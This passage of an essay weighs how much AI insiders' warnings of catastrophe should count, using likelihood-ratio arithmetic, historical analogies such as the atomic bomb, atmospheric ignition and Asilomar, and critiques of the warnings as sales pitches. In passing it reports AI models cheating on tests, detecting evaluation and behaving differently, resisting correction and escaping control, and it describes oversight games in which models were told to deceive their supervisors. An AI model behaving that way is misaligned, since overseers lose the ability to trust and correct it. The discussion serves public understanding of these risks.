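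Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, because companies and institutions adopt new technology slowly and can limit what it is allowed to do. This is a good reason to doubt that a clever model would quickly become a powerful one. The argument is weaker for AI companies, which already use AI for much of their own work and are under pressure to give it more freedom.

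Others accept that AI could become very powerful but expect it to take longer. Ege Erdil, a researcher of trends in AI progress, argued in 2025 that automating AI research would not speed it up as much as many people expect, because progress also depends on experiments, which need scarce computing power. A company with a million automated researchers might still have to wait for results. He therefore expected full automation to be decades away. The rapid progress of 2026 is evidence against the longest timelines, but it does not show that research no longer depends on scarce computing power.

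If Erdil is right, governments and companies have decades to prepare, where Christiano thinks they may have only months.

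## What the past cases imply for trusting AI insiders

Most people cannot check for themselves whether Christiano or Erdil is right about AI, but they can take into account that so many of the people building it are alarmed. How much that should change their minds depends on how often insiders also raise alarms about harmless technologies.

### An alarm as evidence

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of new technologies are catastrophically dangerous, and that insiders raise an alarm about 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 technologies, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe, so insiders raise alarms about 40 dangerous ones and 190 safe ones. Only 40 of the 230 alarms are about a real danger, so hearing an alarm should raise the probability of danger from 5% to about 17%.

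If insiders were more nervous and sounded alarms about 40% of the safe technologies, they would give 380 false alarms alongside the 40 correct ones. An alarm would then raise the probability that a technology is dangerous to only about 10%.

The likelihood ratio is how many times as often insiders sound an alarm when a danger is real as when it is not. It is 4 in the first case and 2 in the second. Multiplying the odds of danger before an alarm by this ratio gives the odds after it. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, so a ratio of 4 raises them to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%.

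An alarm can be good evidence even if insiders usually keep quiet. If loyalty to their employers meant that they warned about only 30% of dangerous technologies and 5% of safe ones, they would still be six times as likely to warn about a dangerous technology as a safe one, and an alarm would raise the probability of danger from 5% to 24%.

Nobody knows the real rates, and a handful of famous cases isn't enough to estimate them. But the cases suggest that some kinds of alarm are weaker evidence than others. AI Impacts quotes Paul Berg recalling in 2015 that the committee behind the 1974 letter thought the experiments "probably had little or no risk", though nobody could say the risk was zero. Scientists who speak up whenever they cannot rule out a disaster will raise many false alarms. Berg was looking back after forty years of safety, so he may have remembered less fear than there was. Still,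 an insider's statement that a catastrophe is possible is much weaker evidence of danger than an insider's estimate that its probability is above 10%.

### A thousand signatures

Witnesses' likelihood ratios multiply only if the witnesses are independent, meaning that each would have separate reasons for being wrong. Ten independent witnesses with a ratio of 2 each would have a combined ratio of 1,024, enough to raise a probability of 5% to 98%. Multiplying the ratios of the 1,134 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day would make almost anything they agreed on certain, but that calculation fails because they would share some reasons for being wrong.

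The signatories do not meet that condition. Anthropic and OpenAI employed 863 of them, or 76%, according to the copied list in *Pacing the Frontier*. Colleagues see and discuss many of the same internal results, and some signatories, like Jacob Coxon, have worked at both companies. They were also all responding to the same text, which OpenAI had helped to word. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. If all the signatories had taken their view from a single source, a thousand of them would provide no more evidence than one, and a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise a probability of 5% only to about 10%.

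The signatures count for more than that because some of the signatories have seen different things. Engineers at Google and Anthropic work with different models, so if both find that AI is taking over their research, those are two observations. The signatures are most informative about what people notice separately in their own jobs, and least informative about what superintelligence would do, since nobody has observed it and most of the signatories have probably heard the same arguments.

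A petition also counts only the people who agree with it, so the list does not show how many employees read the statement and decided not to sign. In 1945, Farrington Daniels's poll of the Chicago scientists was a better guide to opinion than Szilard's petition, because they could choose among several answers. A secret ballot in which everyone at the AI companies gave a probability and a date would be more useful than another thousand signatures.

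### The AI alarm beside the earlier cases

| | Atomic weapons, 1939–1949 | Igniting the air, 1942 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the mechanism specified? | Yes for the bomb, loosely for a future war | Yes, nitrogen fusion | Yes, as a chain of steps | Yes for the early steps, loosely for a takeover |
| Can anyone calculate the risk? | The size of the explosion, but not the chance of war | Largely, from known physics | No | No agreed method |
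| Can anyone test it safely at small scale? | The chain reaction, but not the politics | Partly, by measuring how often nitrogen fuses | Yes, with weakened bacteria and mice | Cheating and break-ins, but not a takeover |
| Is the claim technical or political? | Both | Technical | Mostly technical | Both |
| What could the alarmed gain or lose? | Influence and funding; later, favour with officials | Delay to a bomb they wanted | Their own experiments; freedom from legislation | Jobs and shares; influence over regulation |
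| Who decides? | Presidents and a few advisers | A few scientists and officials | Biologists, then the NIH and some local councils | Mostly the companies |

AI is closer to recombinant DNA than to atmospheric ignition in how far its risks can be calculated and tested. A physicist who thought the atmosphere might ignite could look up the fusion rate, change it and see how the safety factor changed. But AI Impacts points out that AI researchers have no agreed way to calculate the risk of extinction. If one researcher puts it at 1% and another at 20%, they can't trace their disagreement to a step in a shared calculation.

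The biologists had no such calculation either, but they could test several steps in the chain without risking an epidemic. AI companies can do some of this testing, and they have found that today's models cheat. But Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AI safety at Google, wrote in a comment on "Pacing the Frontier", "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters." AI models can often detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, which bacteria in a mouse's gut cannot do. A weak model's failure to escape is also weak evidence that a much stronger one would fail. Good test results should therefore reassure people less about AI than they did about *E. coli* K-12.

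The last steps of the mechanism, where the stakes are highest, are also the vaguest. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) reviews the assumptions behind claims that AI threatens humanity's existence, and argues that researchers and regulators should pay less attention to the worst conceivable outcome and more to how people build AI into society. This argument is useful for the last steps, because how much harm a clever system could do depends on what people have connected it to and who could disconnect it. The argument is less persuasive about the early steps, which OpenAI and Anthropic have already observed.

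The people who raised the alarm in 1974 could also stop the experiments, because there were few of them and they did the work themselves. Today's insiders say they cannot do the same, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes them asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whose own company was in the race, wrote that "racing forward at all costs" seems absurd to anyone who takes the stakes seriously.

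### Which claims insiders are good at

The atomic scientists did better on technical forecasts than on political ones. The Franck group was right to within weeks about the first Soviet bomb, while Einstein's committee saw no solution short of ending war. But some technical judgments were also wrong. The biologists of 1974 misjudged whether K-12 could cause an epidemic because they were experts on genes and knew little about gut bacteria, and the designers of Castle Bravo misjudged their own bomb. Insiders have been most reliable about what they could soon build, and less reliable about how it would affect things they had not studied, such as the human gut or foreign governments.

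The AI warning combines several kinds of claims. The claim closest to the insiders' own work is that AI is taking over AI research. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of training at Anthropic, wrote that models do more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. His colleague Alex Cloud wrote that he still wrote his own code a year earlier but now only gives instructions. They can hardly be mistaken about their own working day. They would find it harder to know how much faster the whole company is progressing as a result, because people who feel more productive don't always produce more.

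The next claim is that this will lead to a rapid acceleration. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that in September 2026 Hinton, scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio, a professor who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, warned in a joint paper that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. Insiders know more than most people about what limits their research, but this technical forecast concerns a process that nobody has seen run to its end.

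Insiders' past forecasts of how fast AI would advance have been wrong in both directions. I. J. Good expected a machine cleverer than people before 2000. Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade and is now at Google, wrote that the pace of progress keeps surprising her however often she revises her predictions. If her experience is typical, insiders have lately underestimated how fast models improve. They may still overestimate how fast everything else will change. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) cites Demis Hassabis's forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, which drug developers find hard to take seriously.

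Whether a far more capable system would resist correction is also a technical question, but it concerns a system that does not exist. Training models gives insiders some relevant experience, much as cloning genes did for Berg's group. Whether such a system would then defeat governments and armies depends on computer security, military logistics and how quickly officials react. AI researchers have no special training in any of these.

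The political claims are even further from the insiders' expertise. "Pacing the Frontier" says that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone, and its signatories have watched this happen at work. But their work has not shown them whether China would accept limits or whether inspectors could enforce them. In 1945 the Franck group also went from good evidence about the bomb to a hopeful guess about what the great powers would agree to.

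The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, divides Coxon's claims in a similar way. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that Coxon can testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, since he worked at the two companies for about three years. Marcus considers some of the other claims speculative or outside Coxon's expertise. That seems right, and it means that Coxon's much-quoted statement that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone is better evidence of what the builders believe than of what AI could do.

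### Whether the warnings are advertising

Many critics think the alarm helps sell the product. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are telling investors that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented amounts of money. Serazio (2026) makes a similar case in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. The timing of Hubinger's post encouraged suspicion, because he published his estimate just weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people saw the post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing.

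It is hard to believe that Hubinger was marketing Anthropic. He said that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and companies do not usually advertise that they don't know how to make their product safe. Coxon gave up his job. Swante Scholz of Google wrote under his own name that he worried his company was making a catastrophe more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called what the industry is doing "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". The anonymous signatories could not gain fame by signing.

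The suspicion is more reasonable when the speaker runs a company. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Professor med KI-advarsel* reports that Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, suggested that the American AI giants want regulation because it would slow down everyone behind them and keep them in first place. A rule that froze the current ranking would suit the leaders, but a verified slowdown that applied to them first would not, so the details of a proposal are a better guide to motive than the speech that introduces it. Bengio, a professor who does not run an AI company, told the news agency AFP that he had long expected such warnings.

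A motive to exaggerate also has a limited effect on the probability of danger. It makes insiders more likely to sound an alarm when there is no danger, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. At exactly 1, the alarm provides no evidence, so someone who began at 5% should stay at 5%. The probability should fall below 5% only if insiders warn more often about safe technologies than about dangerous ones, which would be very strange. Insiders can also benefit from a technology that is really dangerous, as physicists gained money and influence from the atomic bomb. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) accept that Amodei, Altman and Musk may be serving themselves, but argue that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic.

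Ball thinks that being in the industry makes people less reliable, though he does not accuse Coxon or Hubinger of bad faith. He also criticizes reporters for not asking Hubinger how he arrived at his number, which to Ball seems "plucked out of thin air". When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face breach, which was already public. Ball's complaint is fair, because an insider who argues from public evidence deserves no more credence than anyone else making the same argument. Insiders should get extra weight only when they report things that outsiders cannot see.

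Ball's broader objection, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, is that the industry has set the terms of the debate. He argues that the main problem with the insiders' claims is how they frame AI, whatever the probabilities. If people see AI as the creation of geniuses, too powerful for anyone else to understand, he says, they will let its makers decide what to do about it. He quotes Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

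Bender adds that the warnings draw attention away from present harm. In November, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, she told KIRO 7 that regulators should look at damage to the environment, labour, education and healthcare (*UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage*, 2026). Six months earlier she had described the companies' alarms to the BBC as "unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). That description now looks wrong, because AI has since broken into real companies and produced hundreds of new mathematical results. Her point about attention does not depend on it, though, because fraud and deepfakes are worth stopping whether or not AI ever threatens to take over.

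Asilomar gives good reason to worry about who sets the agenda, because its organisers left out weapons and commerce. But not all AI insiders ignore present problems. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic listed labour markets, democratic institutions and the environment in her comment, and asked for binding regulation. And even if insiders neglect one danger, that doesn't show that another they warn about is imaginary.

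### Believers and converts

People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to choose to work on it. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, describe a subculture in the industry that "fervently believes they are building a machine god". They argue that AI's pessimists and enthusiasts share the belief that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable.

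Self-selection makes it hard to interpret a count of alarmed insiders. Dotiwalla wrote that he had dedicated his career to AI safety because he already believed AI could go very well or very badly. If someone joins a company because they are worried, the fact that they are still worried five years later tells us little new. Selection also works in the other direction, because some of the people who fear the technology most refuse to build it or resign. Jonathan Beckwith stayed away from Asilomar because he wanted the research to stop altogether. Because of both effects, the insiders who remain are not a fair sample of informed opinion.

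Warnings are better evidence when they come from scientists who joined a field before they began to worry about it. Hinton became alarmed only in his seventies, so he cannot have entered the field to prevent a disaster. Kate Adamala had won a grant to build mirror cells before she decided that nobody should build them. Turning against one's own past work is embarrassing, so people probably do it less often without a good reason.

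Converts are easy to overrate, however, because the press is much more interested in scientists who become frightened than in those who calm down. Berg and Watson both signed the 1974 letter but later became less worried, and they were right to be less worried about an epidemic. A fair count would include AI researchers who stopped worrying, as well as people like LeCun who never became alarmed.

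### Reasons to understate the danger

Insiders also have reasons to play down a danger. They have salaries, shares and friends at work, and few people like to think their job may help to kill everyone. The builders of the Teton Dam were certain they had solved its problems, and the company that made the Three Mile Island reactor failed to act on its own engineer's warning. This is why Adrian Kent, in the dispute over particle colliders, wanted people with no stake in an experiment to help decide how much risk was acceptable.

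Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, thinks competition makes AI companies do minimal work on catastrophic risks, even though most industry leaders believe things could go terribly wrong. If he is right, the leaders could be giving honest public estimates of the risk while acting as if it were much lower. Coxon similarly remarked that fear of rivals helps people at Anthropic justify continuing.

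We cannot assume that the motives to exaggerate and to understate cancel out, because they may affect different claims. To please investors without alarming them, an executive could overstate how powerful AI is about to become and understate how likely the company is to lose control of it. The safest approach is to ask how much each statement could harm the speaker. By that test, an AI company's claim that its models "will soon do the work of a thousand scientists" deserves less weight than an admission that it does not know how to control them, because the admission could hurt the company.

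### The ignition analogy

Both sides of the AI debate cite past cases. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book it covers, cite cases where people ignored a catastrophic risk, such as leaded petrol and Chernobyl. The reviewer answers with failed predictions, including Yudkowsky's claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, but concedes that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. Examples chosen to support one side are weak evidence, so it matters more whether people get the details of each case right.

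In his comment on "Pacing the Frontier", Alex Zhao of OpenAI wrote that the Manhattan Project's scientists thought the bomb might "ignite all of the oxygen in the atmosphere" but tested it anyway. He feared that competition with China would lead people to take similar risks with AI. The physicists had worried about nitrogen, not oxygen, and by July 1945 they had good arguments that the air would not burn.

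A rebuttal published online in August went through the physics and argued that the scientists had not gambled with the world, because they had shown before the test that the probability was zero. This corrects the main error in Zhao's version but overstates what the scientists had shown. The rebuttal relies mostly on the 1946 report, which came after the test and did not rule out every kind of burning.

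The real history supports Zhao's worry better than the version he used. The physicists feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and they went ahead without the experiments that Compton and Oppenheimer had wanted. Germany surrendered two months before the test, but the project still did not wait for those experiments. The physicists happened to have several other arguments that the atmosphere would not ignite, and their bomb was far too small to heat enough air. Nobody has shown that AI companies under the same pressure have a comparable margin of safety.

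### The "Compton constant"

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, draws the opposite lesson from the same episode. He wants AI companies to calculate the danger of their work, as the Manhattan Project did. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he says that it is not enough for them to "feel good about it" and that they must express the risk as a percentage. He puts the chance that highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence at 90%, and hopes that governments would be more willing to agree on safety rules if several companies agreed on a figure.

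In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek, Tegmark and colleagues named the probability that superintelligent AI escapes human control the "Compton constant". They had language models play four games in which a weaker model tries to supervise a stronger one. For a fixed gap in ability, they estimated that supervision would succeed between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time, depending on the game. Tegmark's 90% is close to the failure rate in the worst game, about 91%.

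The experiment is a sensible start, but it measures something very different from the risk of losing control of superintelligence. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, and they acknowledge that the games were much simpler than real supervision. They present their method as a way to estimate the constant once someone has tried it in realistic settings. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also lacked a key measurement, but they knew the laws that governed it and could choose a value that was almost certainly too high. Nobody yet knows which assumptions would be pessimistic enough for AI.

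The paper makes a more useful point about repeated risks. If each new generation of AI carries a probability *p* of permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after *n* generations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a risk of 10% each time, that chance drops below half after seven generations. With a risk of three in a million, it takes about 231,000 generations. The formula assumes that the risk stays the same, but it may fall as people learn from each generation or rise as models become harder to control. Still, the formula shows that a limit set for one atomic test would be far too lax if people took the same risk every few months indefinitely.

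The figure attributed to Compton has also become less reliable with each retelling. Engels and colleagues call the story apocryphal and give three in 100,000, ten times Buck's figure, while The Guardian makes the same mistake as Horgan and gives one in three million. These two figures differ by a factor of 90.

### Appeals to Asilomar

AI researchers also held a conference at Asilomar, in 2017, which produced the Asilomar Principles, a list of aims for developing AI safely. Leaders of AI labs agreed to them, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. One principle was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Nine years later, employees of the leading companies were complaining that competition made them cut corners.

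The 1975 and 2017 Asilomar meetings had little in common apart from the place. The biologists had already stopped some of their experiments, and the NIH, which paid for much of their research, turned their recommendations into rules. The AI principles were not accompanied by a pause, and no funder was able to enforce them. A closer equivalent would be an agreement backed by suppliers of computing power or money, who would refuse to serve anyone who broke it.

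MIRI, a Californian institute that has long warned about AI, published Katja Grace's study of the 1975 Asilomar conference, which examined it for lessons. The findings are awkward for people who cite Asilomar as a success. The dangers it addressed proved "effectively nonexistent", although the conference probably improved laboratory safety and may have averted regulation. The study did not try to settle whether regulation was needed, and so whether averting it would have been good. Someone who thinks AI companies need outside control therefore has reason to hesitate before citing Asilomar as a model, since it may have helped scientists avoid such control.

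### Compton's limit and the odds for AI

Compton's reported limit of three in a million is far below the odds that AI insiders give. Hubinger's 10% is about 33,000 times as high. Even if Hubinger had exaggerated the risk a thousandfold, it would be one in 10,000, still about 33 times Compton's limit.

However, Hubinger's number is an estimate of how likely a disaster is, while Compton's was the highest risk at which he would go ahead. An estimate can be factually wrong, but a threshold like Compton's is a judgement about what a gamble is worth, so people who agree on all the facts can set different ones. Compton's threshold was therefore no evidence about whether air would burn, and we cannot infer from Hubinger's estimate what risk he would find acceptable.

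Few people have proposed a threshold for acceptable risk from AI. AI Impacts found one from Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, who wrote that his limit "might be as high as" 2% if AI would answer humanity's greatest questions. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Aaronson's limit is nearly 7,000 times Compton's, yet Hubinger's estimate is at least five times higher than Aaronson's limit.

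The estimates for AI are also less firm than the comparison suggests. Axios explains that people inside a lab can use 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, so the figure may change a lot with new evidence. But that uncertainty is no reason to treat the risk as small.

Whoever sets the threshold also has to consider the people who bear the risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers can refuse, but nobody asked the public in 1945 whether it accepted the risk, and AI companies have not asked it either.

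Some insiders continue to build AI even though they think the risk is 10% or more. This does not necessarily mean that they accept such odds. Compton believed he could stop the project, so his threshold could determine whether it continued. A researcher at Anthropic may believe that the risk would be just as high if Anthropic closed, because OpenAI, Google and Chinese companies would carry on. Their decision then depends on how much their own work raises or lowers the risk. This reasoning is coherent, but researchers at every other company can use it too.
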